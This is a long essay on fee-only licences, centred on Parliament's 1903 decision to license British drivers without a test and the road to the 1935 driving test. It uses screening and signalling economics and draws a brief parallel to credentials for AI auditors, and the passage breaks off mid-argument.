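# Licences granted for a fee without a test: the 1903 driving licence and credentials for AI developers and auditors

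## What a licence can tell the public

A licence is legal permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Governments license doctors, drivers, barbers and anglers, and their requirements range from years of training to a small payment. Under Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903, anyone old enough and not disqualified could buy a driving licence for five shillings without showing that they could drive. This was a fee-only licence, meaning that the authority must grant it to any applicant who pays and is not disqualified, without testing their skill.

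Lawmakers have more recently enacted or proposed credentials for artificial intelligence (AI), such as California's register of AI auditors. An AI auditor is a person or firm that assesses an AI system, or a company's controls over it, on behalf of someone else. The company under audit is the auditee. Other credentials cover developers, who build or train AI models, and deployers, who put AI systems to use. A credential's value to the public depends on what the holder had to do to get it, whether the holder is a motorist or an auditor. What does a licence show if the only condition is payment?

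### Licences, registers and certificates

People use the word "licence" loosely, but a rod fishing licence is a licence in the strict sense. According to the British government's guide *Buy a rod fishing licence*, anyone who fishes for trout, salmon or eel in England and Wales and cannot show a licence risks a fine of up to £2,500. A 12-month licence for trout and coarse fishing costs £36.80. The buyer takes no test and can buy the licence for somebody else.

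Registration is entry on an official list, usually after giving identifying details and paying a fee. It may be compulsory. Most British organisations that process personal data must pay an annual fee to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. According to the government page *Pay the data protection fee*, the fee is £52 or £78 for most of them, and each payer's name and address then go on a public register. ICO's *Download the register* accurately calls this list the "register of fee payers", since an entry is evidence that an organisation has paid but not that it handles data well.

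Certification is a statement by an examining body that a person, firm or product meets a stated standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, adds that the examining body must be a third party, independent of whoever provides what is being examined. Certification does not by itself stop uncertified people from working. The economist Milton Friedman gave the example of American accountants in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962): in most states anybody could practise accountancy, but only people who had passed a particular test could call themselves certified public accountants.

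Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. Many companies, for example, advertise a certificate under ISO 9001, a quality management standard that IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) names as one of the two standards people most often associate with certification. A certifier inspects the company, and an accreditation body inspects the certifier. Designation is an official decision that a particular organisation has shown the expertise needed for a role. In conformity assessment, it means more narrowly that a government authorises a body to carry out specified assessments, according to the 2004 edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary, as reproduced by the German metrology institute PTB. In Britain, for example, the government authorises garages to perform the annual MOT roadworthiness test.

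Friedman reserved "licensing" for arrangements that require some demonstration of competence, and used "registration" for any scheme that accepts anyone willing to sign up, with or without a fee. In his terms, the five-shilling driving licence was a registration. The law called it a licence, and it was one in the sense that driving without it was an offence, but Friedman's usage is a good guide to how much the public could infer from it.

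### Five jobs, one of which needs a test

An authority can use a licence to identify the holder, screen out unfit applicants, attach conditions, make revocation possible and raise money. Most of these uses do not require an examination.

A licence can identify its holder. Friedman gives the example of taxi drivers, who are well placed to rob passengers they pick up at night. The authorities therefore list the drivers, give each a number and require them to display it in the cab. A passenger who remembers the number can help the police find the driver. The scheme needs each driver's name, address and number, and it works just as well however badly they drive.

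Licence conditions need a rule and somebody to enforce it. The holder of a rod licence may use only a limited number of rods, and a licensed salmon angler must report a catch return every year, even after a year without fishing. Revocation, the temporary or permanent withdrawal of a licence after misconduct or failure, needs a record of who holds a licence, evidence of what they did and a legal power to act on it. An authority can revoke a licence even if it grants one to everyone who applies. Licences can also raise money. The rod licence pays for restocking and habitat work, and Friedman observed that registration is sometimes a tax device "and nothing more". This income can become a reason to keep a scheme going. According to a working paper from the Pioneer Institute, an American think tank, state legislators resist cuts to occupational licensing partly because they value the fees.

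Screening is different because the authority must learn something about applicants before it lets them start. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, in his 1975 paper *The Theory of "Screening"*, used the word for identifying qualities that differ between individuals or products, and gave the egg sorter as an example of a screening device. A clerk with a birth certificate and a list of convictions can screen out the under-age and the disqualified, but neither document contains information about skill. To screen for skill, the authority needs a competence test, meaning an examination of skill or knowledge that an applicant can fail.

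### How much a credential reveals

The information in a credential can be put as a ratio:

P(credential | competent) / P(credential | incompetent)

The ratio divides the probability that a competent applicant obtains the credential by the probability that an incompetent one does. Multiplying the odds that a random applicant is competent by this ratio gives the odds that a credential holder is competent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the credential carries no information about skill. A fee-only licence that everyone wants and can afford has a ratio of 1.

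Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply for a licence and 600 of them are competent. With a fee and no test, all 1,000 get a licence, so 60% of licence holders are competent, as among the applicants. Now suppose that an imperfect test passes 90% of the competent applicants and 30% of the incompetent ones. Of the 660 people who get a licence, 540 are competent, or 82%. Competent applicants are three times as likely to pass as incompetent ones, so the test triples the odds that a licence holder is competent, from 1.5 to 1 to 4.5 to 1. However, it also fails 60 competent people.

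Defenders of a fee-only licence can reply that revocation will remove incompetent holders later. Suppose the authority issues all 1,000 licences and then removes 10% of the remaining incompetent holders each year, with no new entrants and no wrongful removals. After five years, 236 of the 400 incompetent holders are left, and about 72% of all holders are competent.

| Scheme | Licence holders | Competent holders | Share competent | Ratio |
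|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee only | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 1 |
| Fee only, after five years of removals | 836 | 600 | 72% | 1.7 |
| Test, no removals | 660 | 540 | 82% | 3 |

Revocation therefore adds information, and a licence that somebody has kept for five years is better evidence than a new one. But it would take more than ten years of removals to reach the 82% that the test gives on the first day. In the first five years, incompetent holders would spend about 1,640 person-years at work under the fee-only scheme, compared with 600 under the test. The assumptions also favour revocation, since in practice new applicants keep arriving, and the authority usually discovers incompetence because something has gone wrong.

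A high ratio also does not guarantee that most holders are competent. If only 200 of the 1,000 applicants were competent, the same examiners would license 180 competent people and 240 incompetent ones.

### When a fee can screen by itself

A fee could work as a crude test if only serious people would pay it. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes something similar in a model where employers cannot observe how productive applicants are, but applicants can acquire a visible signal such as education. In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 unit and another produces 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* but costs the more productive group, who find studying easier, only *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has at least a threshold amount *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else.

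A less productive worker skips education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, or when the threshold *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker acquires it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, or when the threshold is below 2. At any threshold between 1 and 2, employers can tell the two groups apart perfectly, although the education has made nobody more productive. This works only if the signal costs more capable people less. Spence pointed out that otherwise everyone will make the same choice and the signal will distinguish nobody.

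If a flat licence fee *f* replaces education, the less productive stay away only if *f* is above 1, and the more productive pay only if *f* is below 1. No fee satisfies both conditions, so a flat fee cannot separate the two groups.

A fee alone can screen out incompetent applicants if the licence is worth more than the fee to competent applicants and less than the fee to incompetent ones. If a licence earns its holder £100 a year for ten years, and the authority again removes 10% of incompetent holders at the end of each year, a competent applicant expects to earn £1,000 and an incompetent one about £650. A fee of £800 would keep out only the incompetent, whereas a fee of £50 would keep out nobody. Their expected earnings differ only because the authority removes incompetent holders. Without the removals, both would expect £1,000 and no fee could separate them.

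Even with good enforcement, real fees may not screen out incompetent applicants. The fee has to be large, and in the example it takes most of what a competent holder would earn. Applicants also have to know how good they are, and a bad driver may sincerely believe he is good. A rich but incompetent applicant can pay a fee that a poor expert can't afford. And in some trades the licence is worth more to incompetent or dishonest people, who save money by doing the work badly.

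### Hidden quality and the case for a minimum standard

That last possibility is close to the problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the classic account of markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In Akerlof's example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. That car is worth only three-quarters of *p* to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

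Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the institutions that counteract this. A fee-only licence does not belong on the list. Akerlof did not model a fee, but adding one is easy. If each seller must pay *f*, only the owners of cars worth *p* − *f* or less will sell, and average quality falls to (*p* − *f*)/2. The fee drives out the owners of the best cars still on sale, because they gained least from selling.

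A minimum standard keeps the worst goods off the market. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, took up Akerlof's problem and found that minimum standards raise welfare in a number of cases, though they are not generally the ideal solution. Akerlof's car example shows how a standard can help. If inspectors ban the worst third of the cars, those of quality below two-thirds, the average quality of the rest is four-thirds, and a buyer values the average car at 2. Every remaining owner is willing to sell at that price, so the ban creates a market for the remaining cars, provided the buyers have enough money.

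Leland's argument supports a standard that somebody checks, but he concluded that a profession setting its own standard will probably set it too high. Michael Metzger re-examined the model in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. He agreed that hidden quality is a general problem but found that a minimum standard may or may not be socially desirable. On this view, evidence that customers cannot judge quality is not enough to justify licensing.

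### What licensing costs

Friedman went further and thought certification could do nearly everything people want from licensing. If customers know too little to judge a practitioner, he argued, published test results would let them choose for themselves. Certified practitioners who charged too much would lose business to uncertified ones, which cannot happen once the law bans the uncertified. He also argued that members of an occupation end up controlling who may enter it. In the 1930s the American Medical Association's council on education told medical schools that they were admitting more students than they could properly train, and within a year or two every school had cut its intake. Higher standards of this kind can leave some patients with no doctor. Svorny (1997) surveyed the literature in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation* and judged the effect of licensing on the quality consumers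 receive to be ambiguous.

The case for certification is weakest when incompetence harms outsiders, as Friedman partly conceded. He accepted that licensing physicians could in principle be justified because an incompetent one might start an epidemic among people who never chose that physician. This exception fits driving much better than barbering. Pedestrians do not choose the drivers around them, so a voluntary certificate for drivers gives them little protection.

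*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) estimates the costs of licensing by comparing occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment, and the average loss was 12% of the total benefit that workers and consumers get from the occupation. Workers bore 70% of the loss. Consumers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which suggests that they saw some gain in quality, but this offset only 80% of the price rise. The Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* notes that the analysis reveals little about medicine and law, which every state licenses. The argument for a test is usually thought strongest in those fields.

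A cheap fee-only licence avoids most of these drawbacks. It keeps hardly anyone out, so customers have no reason to pay a holder more. Friedman still distrusted simple registration because he expected people already in a trade to press for it to become certification, and then licensing.

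## The 1903 driving licence and the decision not to test

Until the end of 1903 a British motorist needed neither a licence nor a number plate. The Locomotives on Highways Act of 1896 allowed light motor vehicles on the roads at up to 14 miles an hour, and the Local Government Board, which wrote the detailed rules, lowered the limit to 12. Many drivers ignored it. The government brought a new bill to the House of Lords on 7 July 1903. According to Hansard (1903), the official report of parliamentary debates, it complained that under the existing law rich offenders paid their fines without difficulty and offended again, and that in many cases there was no satisfactory way to identify them. The Earl of Rosebery, a former prime minister, put the number of motor cars on the roads at about 8,000, with another 10,000 on order.

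Peers told many stories about how hard it was to identify drivers. On 14 July, according to Hansard (1903), the Earl of Camperdown described a speeding driver who had given a constable an innocent man's name. In court the constable could not say whether he had the right man, because the driver had been wearing goggles. At Stratford-on-Avon, a policeman had climbed into a car to identify its driver, who drove off with him and put him down 17 miles away.

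### What the Act required

The UK Parliament's *Motor Car Act 1903* became law on 14 August. Its first section made it an offence to drive "recklessly or negligently", or at a speed or in a manner dangerous to the public. Courts had to consider the road and the traffic on it, including traffic that the driver might reasonably have expected but did not meet. The second section required every car to be registered with a county or county borough council and to display the number the council gave it. Driving a car with a missing or obscured number was an offence.

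The third section created the driving licence. Nobody could drive on a public highway without one, or employ an unlicensed driver. The council "shall grant" a licence to any resident who applied and paid five shillings, a quarter of a pound, unless the applicant was disqualified. Anybody who already held a licence or had been banned by a court was disqualified. So were people under 17, although those over 14 could have a licence limited to motorcycles. The council could not consider anything else. A licence lasted 12 months and could be renewed on the same terms, so a motorist could drive all his life without an official ever watching him drive. He had to produce the licence when a constable asked for it, or face a fine of up to £5.

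Under the fourth section, a court that convicted someone of a driving offence could suspend the offender's licence for as long as it thought fit and disqualify the offender from getting another. It had to endorse the licence with the details of the conviction and send a copy of those details to the council that had granted it. It was an offence to apply for a licence while disqualified or without disclosing an endorsement, and a licence obtained in either way had no effect.

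The bill had changed a good deal in the five weeks since its introduction, except in one respect.

| | Bill in early July | Act of 14 August |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Paid drivers only | All drivers |
| Licence fee | 1 shilling | 5 shillings |
| Minimum age | None | 17, or 14 for motorcycles |
| Fee to register a car | 5 shillings | 20 shillings |
| General speed limit | None | 20 miles an hour |
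| Test of skill | None | None |

### A licence designed for punishment

Lord Balfour of Burleigh, the Secretary for Scotland, steered the bill through the Lords and never presented the licence as evidence of ability. According to Hansard, he said when he introduced the bill that the government did not intend "a test or guarantee of skill". At that stage he wanted to require licences only for people who drove for pay. Other peers objected that amateurs were at least as dangerous as professionals, and a week later he gave way.

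He then explained that if every driver had to hold a licence, a court could endorse or withdraw a rich man's licence and so stop him using a car that had probably cost him a great deal, without sending him to prison. This answered the complaint that fines did not deter the rich. The scheme depended on every driver having a licence that a court could take away, but it did not require a test.

Several peers thought the public should have both protections and pointed to France, where drivers had to pass an examination. Balfour described the examination on 14 July from the accounts of people who had taken it. According to Hansard, an official got into the car and told the candidate to go forward, stop, go backward, stop again and show what he knew of the machinery. The official pasted one photograph of the driver on the certificate and kept another in his office. Balfour thought this a poor test.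 Lord Tweedmouth replied that the French police held examinations in all the great cities and that an imperfect certificate "would be better than none at all".

On 17 July Tweedmouth put to a vote an amendment requiring applicants for a licence to produce a certificate of competence signed by the local chief of police (Hansard, 1903). It lost by 12 votes to 59. That same evening Lord Heneage proposed changing the rule that councils "shall" grant a licence to "may", so that they could refuse drunkards identified by the police. He withdrew the proposal after Balfour objected that a council might then refuse to license anybody.

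The Earl of Rosslyn tried again on 21 July with a different amendment, which would have let a council withhold or cancel a licence if it believed that the driver had "no practical knowledge of the method of driving a car". Rosebery, who had missed the earlier debate, was astonished that the government contemplated no test at all (Hansard, 1903). He said there might be 20,000 of these powerful machines on the roads the next year, with no guarantee of efficiency except "the competency of the driver to pay a shilling". Balfour answered that a certificate would be an "entirely delusive guarantee", and the amendment lost by 37 votes to 52.

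The margin had shrunk from 47 votes to 15 in four days. The division lists show that at least six peers, including the physicist Lord Kelvin, voted against Tweedmouth's certificate on the Friday and for Rosslyn's amendment on the Tuesday. If another eight had changed sides, the Lords would have sent the Commons a bill that allowed councils to refuse licences to people who could not drive.

### Could anyone have run a test?

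Balfour objected first that no government department had agents all over the country who could examine drivers, and that neither the councils nor the police had any technical knowledge. The Earl of Wemyss asked who was to teach the police. These gaps were real in July 1903, but they were a weak reason to give up on testing, because the bill was already creating new work for the same authorities. Councils were going to number every car and issue every licence, and the Local Government Board was going to write new regulations. The load would not have been overwhelming at first either, since Rosebery's 20,000 machines come to an average of fewer than 200 for each of the more than one hundred counties and county boroughs.

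Britain also had a precedent for testing drivers. William McArthur, a Liberal MP, pointed out in the Commons on 4 August that he could not drive a four-wheeled cab along the Thames Embankment without some test of his capacity. According to Hansard, he thought it preposterous that the bill would let anyone who applied take charge of "a ton of iron" capable of 60 miles an hour.

Balfour also worried that standards would differ between councils, so that incompetent candidates would go wherever the examination was easiest. This worry was sensible on 14 July, but a week later he carried his own amendment allowing people to apply only to the council for the area where they lived. He intended it to stop drivers with endorsed licences from getting clean ones elsewhere, but it would also have stopped weak drivers from seeking out a lenient examiner. Some examiners would still have been stricter than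 others, which is a reason to have national regulations rather than no examination.

Two smaller difficulties had easy answers. Balfour said that someone who could drive one type of car might be unable to drive another. The Earl of Craven, who held a French certificate, told him that it named the car the holder could drive. Lord Ribblesdale asked how anyone could learn to drive if he needed a certificate first. Lord Lamington had already said on 14 July that nearly all the large motor firms had places where people could practise off the road. That would not have helped a learner who lived far from such a firm, but Parliament could have exempted learners from the rule. The Act contains a similar exemption for someone who drives an unregistered car to get it registered.

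The danger from hostile councils was more serious. Earl Spencer, who led the opposition in the Lords, had seen resolutions put to county councils that would have kept motor cars off the roads almost entirely. Once applicants could apply only where they lived, a council that refused everyone could have stopped all its residents from driving. Rosslyn's amendment was open to this abuse because it relied on the council's opinion of the applicant's knowledge. Tweedmouth's police certificate was less exposed, particularly as he expected national regulations to lay down what the police should examine. A right of appeal would have helped too, and on 21 July Balfour himself gave one to drivers whose licences a court had suspended for six months or more. His argument about hostile councils is therefore a good reason not to give councils full discretion, but it does not count for much against a test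 with a published standard.

### Would a certificate have meant anything?

Balfour thought that even if the authorities managed to set up a test, it would do harm because people would trust it. On 17 July he predicted that the examiner would make the applicant drive backwards, then forwards, then stop, and that anything short of a very thorough examination would give "a false sense of security". A thorough one would have to cover every sort of emergency, and would take far more money, time and trouble than it was worth.

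The Earl of Onslow, the minister for agriculture, offered his own experience as proof. He had once taken a powerful car to France and deliberately hired a chauffeur with a French certificate. On the first day the man passed another car on the wrong side and threw an old lady out. On the second he ran Onslow's car into a ditch, and Onslow got rid of both him and the car.

This is a real example of false security, but it is only one case, of an employer who relied on a certificate when choosing a driver. Most of the people a bad driver might injure, such as pedestrians, don't see his certificate beforehand and would hardly become less careful because he had one. The people misled by a poor test would be employers, who could protect themselves by trying out a chauffeur before hiring him.

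Even a crude test is informative if good drivers pass it more often than bad ones. Spencer gave the Lords two examples of drivers who might have failed one. That morning, someone had lost control of a car opposite his house and backed it over the pavement and up three steps against his front door. The year before, coming home from dinner, he had found a member of the government stuck outside in a car that the man had backed against the kerb and could not move. Balfour suggested that the cars might have been at fault. That is possible in the first case, but in the second the minister's chauffeur arrived and moved the car at once. A test of only driving forwards, reversing and stopping would have had a fair chance of catching both drivers.

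Earl Russell, a motorist who supported the government, thought a test unnecessary because owners would insist on a competent driver before risking such valuable property. This is plausible for owners who employed a chauffeur, but less so for those who drove themselves and overestimated their own skill. An owner's interest in his car also covers only part of the harm a bad driver can do, since a bad driver can break other people's legs, injure their horses and damage their front doors.

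### Recklessness and incompetence

Balfour's most important argument was that drivers caused accidents by taking risks they should not take, and seldom by a lack of skill. He said the most skilful driver might even be the worst offender, because he relied on his skill to take chances that a weaker driver would avoid. A driving test would therefore miss the people who did most of the damage, and it was better to make reckless driving an offence and make the offender easy to find.

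Experienced motorists agreed with him. Russell said that French drivers, who were perhaps the best qualified, showed far less regard for life and limb than less experienced drivers. In the Commons, John Scott-Montagu, who had introduced his own bills to register cars and license drivers, said that the worst "road hogs" were nearly always very skilled, and that their skill made them dangerously confident. He was sure no motorist would object to a test, but he did not expect it to solve the problems MPs were complaining about.

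Members disagreed about whether incompetent driving caused accidents. The Local Government Board had kept a record of many of them, and Balfour told the Lords on 14 July that there was "no sort of suggestion" in it that incompetence was the cause, but he gave no figures. Rosslyn was confident that amateurs caused most of the accidents. Luke White, a Yorkshire MP, described the "scorchers" as men with a day or two's experience who drove as fast as the machine would go. McArthur said he had seen cars weaving along the Brighton road because their drivers were so incompetent. Walter Long, who as President of the Local Government Board was in charge of the bill in the Commons, blamed some of the worst accidents on brake or steering failures, which testing drivers would not prevent and suspending their licences would not punish.

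Most of these impressions rested only on personal experience or the newspapers, and the newspapers were unreliable. On 14 July Camperdown read out a report about a young woman found badly injured after a motor car frightened her horse and drove on. Ten days later, according to Hansard (1903), the MP Henry Norman told the Commons that no motor car had been involved and that a threshing machine had frightened the horse.

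Recklessness is also hard to separate from incompetence after an accident. A driver who takes a bend too fast may be a daring expert or a beginner who has misjudged it. The police had spent years enforcing a speed limit, so they were likely to notice and report speed. Balfour himself struggled with the distinction. When Lord Burghclere asked him whether somebody who endangered the public through incompetence alone would commit an offence under the bill, Balfour replied that the court would have to decide "the degree of the incompetent recklessness". He later agreed to add the word "negligently", which appears in the Act. The courts could then punish a driver who was merely inept, but only after he had put somebody in danger.

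Even if Balfour was right about the causes of accidents, his conclusion does not follow without some estimate of how many a test would prevent. If recklessness caused 80 of every 100 accidents and incompetence the other 20, a crude test that kept half of the incompetent drivers off the road would still prevent about ten, which might or might not justify the cost of the examiners. Parliament could also have tested drivers and still punished the reckless ones. William Burdett-Coutts, a Conservative MP, made the same point about the speed limit, which the government also wanted to replace with the offence of reckless driving. He saw no reason not to have both.

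The argument does establish that a test could not have replaced the power to take a licence away. A reckless driver can behave well for half an hour beside an examiner. His recklessness may show only after months or years on the road, and the authorities need some way to respond when it does. Supporters of a test accepted this, and none of their amendments would have removed the power to suspend or endorse licences.

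### Deaf drivers and dangerous cars

After the vote of 21 July, Rosslyn proposed a much more modest amendment, which would have allowed a council to refuse a licence to anyone "physically or mentally incapacitated", such as a blind man or a lunatic. Balfour had some sympathy with the aim but called the proposal unworkable. He asked what degree of deafness should disqualify a driver and how a county council could judge a man's sanity. He argued that a court could deal with such a man if he drove dangerously.

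Rosebery congratulated the government on its consistent policy "to authorise incapacity of every kind" on the roads. He asked Balfour to imagine being nearly run down at his own park gate by a stone-deaf neighbour who could not hear the carriage wheels. Would Balfour not feel entitled, he asked, to tell the county council that this man was unfit to drive? The Lords rejected the amendment without a division.

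Balfour had a point about borderline cases, but blindness is not one, and a clerk could have checked for it as easily as for age. On 17 July Balfour had accepted a minimum age of 16, remarking that it raised a question of principle, since "the proposal is that anybody shall have a licence". Having accepted one ground for refusal, he found it harder to explain why there should be no others. In the Commons the Liberal MP Ernest Soares complained that the bill would license a man too short-sighted or too gouty in the fingers to drive safely. Soares also noted that a regulation under the Act of 1896 required the person in charge of a motor vehicle to be "competent to control and direct its use", although nobody tested whether drivers were.

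Lord Kelvin wanted the law to cover the car as well as the driver. His amendment would have let the Local Government Board make regulations against cars that were dangerous because they were badly built or had too much engine power. Two other peers had already tried to keep racing cars off the roads, one by refusing to register any car that could exceed 30 miles an hour on the flat and the other by limiting engine power in proportion to weight. Balfour's advisers had told him that about 55% of the cars then in use would fail these tests, and that anybody could get around them by changing the gears in a few moments.

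Balfour argued against Kelvin that nobody could measure an engine's real horsepower once it was in the car. Kelvin, one of the most eminent physicists alive, replied that this could be done "without the slightest difficulty". Rosebery said he would take Kelvin's word over that of an anonymous expert, and proposed that the two meet. Balfour agreed to try to arrange it, and Kelvin withdrew his amendment. Kelvin was surely the better authority on engine power, but Balfour had also objected that owners could alter a car after its inspection. That objection would have needed an answer, and regular inspections might have provided one, though at some expense.

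### The Commons and the promised test

The House of Commons debated the bill on 4 August, very late in the session. Long told members that public feeling had turned strongly against motorists because of their "disgraceful abuse" of their rights, and he concentrated on identification. He said that a car had recently come round a corner, nearly driven into his horse and gone before he could do anything. If the car had carried a number, he could have summoned its owner. Licensing drivers was part of the same plan. Norman, a keen motorist, guessed that identification alone would prevent 90% of motoring offences.

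Soares called the bill's five-shilling fee for registering a car "the height of meanness", because the counties had to maintain the roads, manage the police and put up warning signs that would need lights at night. Lord Herries had asked for £1 on 17 July for much the same reason. Balfour had replied that the government did not intend the fees as a source of revenue, and that he would rather leave the matter to the Commons, where questions of taxation might arise. The Act set the registration fee at 20 shillings, the £1 Herries had requested. The driver's fee rose from one shilling to five, probably to help the counties with the same costs, though this is an inference from the argument about cars.

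Even after the increase, the fee did not screen drivers. Norman mentioned small cars on sale for £125, and five shillings is 0.2% of that, so anyone who could afford such a car could afford the licence, however badly they drove.

McArthur then asked for a test. He said it was not his business to design one, but the government should make sure that anybody with a licence could control a car. Long called out "Hear, hear", and McArthur asked whether the government would put a test into the bill. Long replied that the licence was at present "only a certificate authorising to drive", which is the clearest official statement of what it was. He said he was prepared to change it into one that people would receive only after "some test of efficiency". McArthur thanked him and ended his speech. On 6 August, *Motor Cars* (1903), a cabled report in New Zealand's Hastings Standard, said that the government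 had agreed to test drivers before licensing them.

Ten days after Long's promise, the bill became law without a test. It is unclear what happened to the promise, but the Commons were short of time and had a bigger dispute to settle, over the speed limit. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1903) shows members debating it at length on 7 August. They rejected 25 miles an hour by 183 votes to 42 and 15 by 178 to 51, and the government accepted 20 as a compromise. One opponent of the limit warned that a determined group could still block the bill so late in the session. Long admitted that much of what they were doing was speculative, and he agreed to limit the Act to three years, which would at least require Parliament to reconsider it.

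Lord Redesdale urged the House of Lords to settle the question of competence before the bill passed, arguing that the law would be very difficult to amend afterwards. Most drivers did not face a compulsory test until 1935.

### Taking a licence away

Without a test, the licence protected the public only as far as the courts could suspend it and the police could enforce the suspension. Balfour worried that a driver might collect licences from several councils, show one to the court for endorsement and keep a clean one "up his sleeve" for next time. His remedy was "one man one licence", obtainable in one place. He also confirmed that an endorsement would carry over when the driver renewed. Together with the copy that the court had to send to the council, these rules gave the licensing authority a record of a driver's convictions that no authority had kept before.

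The Act's powers of endorsement and suspension did not apply to a first or second offence of simply exceeding the speed limit, so neither offence was recorded on the licence. Speeding was the offence the police knew best how to prove, and it accounted for most of the cases Camperdown had read out from a single day's newspaper. A third offence did count, but a court in another county would have to learn about the first two from the police or another court.

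Suspension was also hard to enforce against somebody prepared to drive without a licence. A constable had to stop the car before he could ask to see one. The Act made it an offence to lend a licence or to use another person's, but its licensing rules did not require a photograph like the one on the French certificate, so a borrowed licence might pass at the roadside. Balfour's opponents predicted these problems before anyone held a licence, so their predictions are not evidence of how often disqualified drivers later went on driving. On 21 July the Earl of Kimberley asked whether the authorities would photograph a man who had lost his licence and circulate his picture around the country. Balfour answered that such a man could not get a second licence. Kimberley replied that he could drive without one in another part of the country until somebody found him out, and asked how the government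 proposed to detect such people. Hansard records no answer before the House voted.

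## The compulsory driving test of 1935 and what testing added

The Motor Car Act of 1903 was meant to last three years, but Parliament kept renewing it through bills that extended expiring laws, before eventually making it permanent. Herbert Morrison, the transport minister, told MPs this in February 1930 as a warning against temporary measures (Hansard, 1930).

The Spectator's *Safer Roads* (1929) put the number of road accidents at 27,161 in 1909, the first year with statistics, and 147,582 in 1928, when more than 6,000 people died. Accidents had risen almost exactly in line with the number of motor vehicles, so there was no evidence in these figures that drivers were getting better or worse.

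### Why ministers kept refusing

In July 1927 an MP asked for a standard test for all drivers. Wilfrid Ashley, then transport minister, replied that he knew of no evidence that a substantial proportion of accidents came from a lack of ability that a test would reveal (Hansard, 1927). He added that a universal test would be expensive and "might become perfunctory". The draft traffic bill he had circulated that spring ruled out even an examination of physical fitness, and applicants would only have to declare that they had no disability, according to *The Proposed Changes in Motor Law* (1927) in the trade paper Commercial Motor.

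The Royal Commission on Transport agreed with Ashley in July 1929. According to Commercial Motor's *Comments upon the Report of the Royal Commission*, the Commission thought that no test of knowledge and experience could be effective, so a declaration of fitness would have to do. The Spectator approved, arguing that the drivers who "cut in" were generally skilful, not novices. Balfour had said much the same in 1903.

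The House of Lords returned to the question on 12 December 1929, when Viscount Cecil tried to write a test of competence into Morrison's new traffic bill. Earl Russell, who had thought a test unnecessary in 1903, was now steering the government's bill through the Lords. According to Hansard (1929), he said that inexperience had caused only 1.4% of accidents in 1928. Earl Howe looked up the table and found other causes that he thought an examiner would correct:

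| Cause of accident, 1928 | Share |
|---|---|
| Inattention, confusion or lack of judgment | 6.0% |
| Lack of caution at road junctions | 5.8% |
| Improper overtaking and cutting in | 4.0% |
| Failing to keep to the near side | 3.1% |
| Inexperience | 1.4% |
| Total | 20.3% |

Howe's total is probably too high, because skilled drivers also overtake badly when they are in a hurry. Russell's figure is surely too low, because whoever filled in the accident return could see that a car had been on the wrong side of the road but often would not know whether the driver had ever learned to keep to the correct side.

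Howe's other statistics were weaker evidence. London bus drivers, who had to pass a strict test, were involved in 8.6% of fatal accidents and car drivers in 29%, but he did not say how many buses and cars there were or how far they travelled.

Russell also argued that a test easy enough to give to everyone would be worthless. He said road sense came from experience, and that London bus drivers gained it in three weeks of intensive training. He thought a thorough test would also take three weeks and would cost £15. Cecil answered that an examination alone cannot make a good engineer either, but nobody rejects engineering examinations for that reason.

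Howe opposed making the test compulsory because he thought it impossible to examine the two million existing licensed drivers all at once. He suggested a voluntary test instead, because he expected courts to ask any driver who came before them whether he had passed. Lord Banbury imagined a magistrate telling such a driver that, having passed, he was free to run over Lord Banbury.

To keep the number of tests manageable, Earl Grey proposed testing only people applying for their first licence. Russell called it unthinkable to examine only newcomers and leave two million supposedly unfit drivers on the road, but five years later Parliament limited the test to new drivers.

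The motoring organisations opposed any examination, and Cecil said they were the only witnesses before the Royal Commission to do so. Lord Newton pointed out that the big associations in the motor trade had their own men tested before letting them drive.

### The Act of 1930

The *Road Traffic Act 1930* replaced the 1903 Act but kept the five-shilling licence. Applicants now also had to make a declaration of physical fitness. If an applicant admitted to a disease or disability likely to make his driving dangerous, the council had to refuse him, though in many cases he could still get a licence by paying for a test and passing it. A council could also revoke a licence if it later found the holder unfit.

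Britain had a driving test from the early 1930s, but only for applicants who declared a disability. Applicants who had never sat in a car did not have to take it, and neither did those who lied about a disability on the form, unless someone found out.

The Act also abolished the general speed limit of 20 miles an hour for private cars, which Morrison said probably not one MP observed, and made insurance against injury to third parties compulsory. Like a test, compulsory insurance can keep some bad drivers off the road, because insurers lose money on them and so have a reason to charge them more or refuse to cover them. But insurers usually identify bad drivers from their claims, and the main use of insurance is to pay victims. At first it sometimes failed to do even that. If a driver had made a false statement to get his policy, the insurer could repudiate it, and the victim then had to sue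 the driver, bankrupt him and finally pursue the insurer. In 1934 Parliament made the insurer liable as soon as the victim won a judgment against the driver, unless the insurer got a court to declare the policy void.

Casualties fell for two years after the Act and then climbed back. In November 1932 another transport minister, John Pybus, still refused to introduce a test. According to Hansard (1932), he was not convinced that any substantial proportion of accidents came from faults that a test would reveal. Asked whether that was a reason to investigate the cause of every accident, he said he was proposing to do so. By then, ministers had been citing the lack of evidence for five years.

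### Stanley's case for a test

Over 7,000 people died on the roads in 1933 and more than 216,000 were injured, according to Hansard (1934). In March 1934 Oliver Stanley, who had succeeded Pybus, presented a new bill that contained a speed limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas, pedestrian crossings and a compulsory driving test. Stanley told MPs that the motoring organisations had expressed "complete hostility" to the test and intended to fight it to the end (Hansard, *Road Traffic Bill*). He still hoped that they would help him run it.

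Stanley argued for the test without disputing his opponents' facts. He accepted that a reckless driver could behave long enough to pass, but pointed out that this driver was already on the road. He also granted, for the sake of argument, that beginners caused few accidents because they were too frightened to drive fast. He expected most people to pass eventually.

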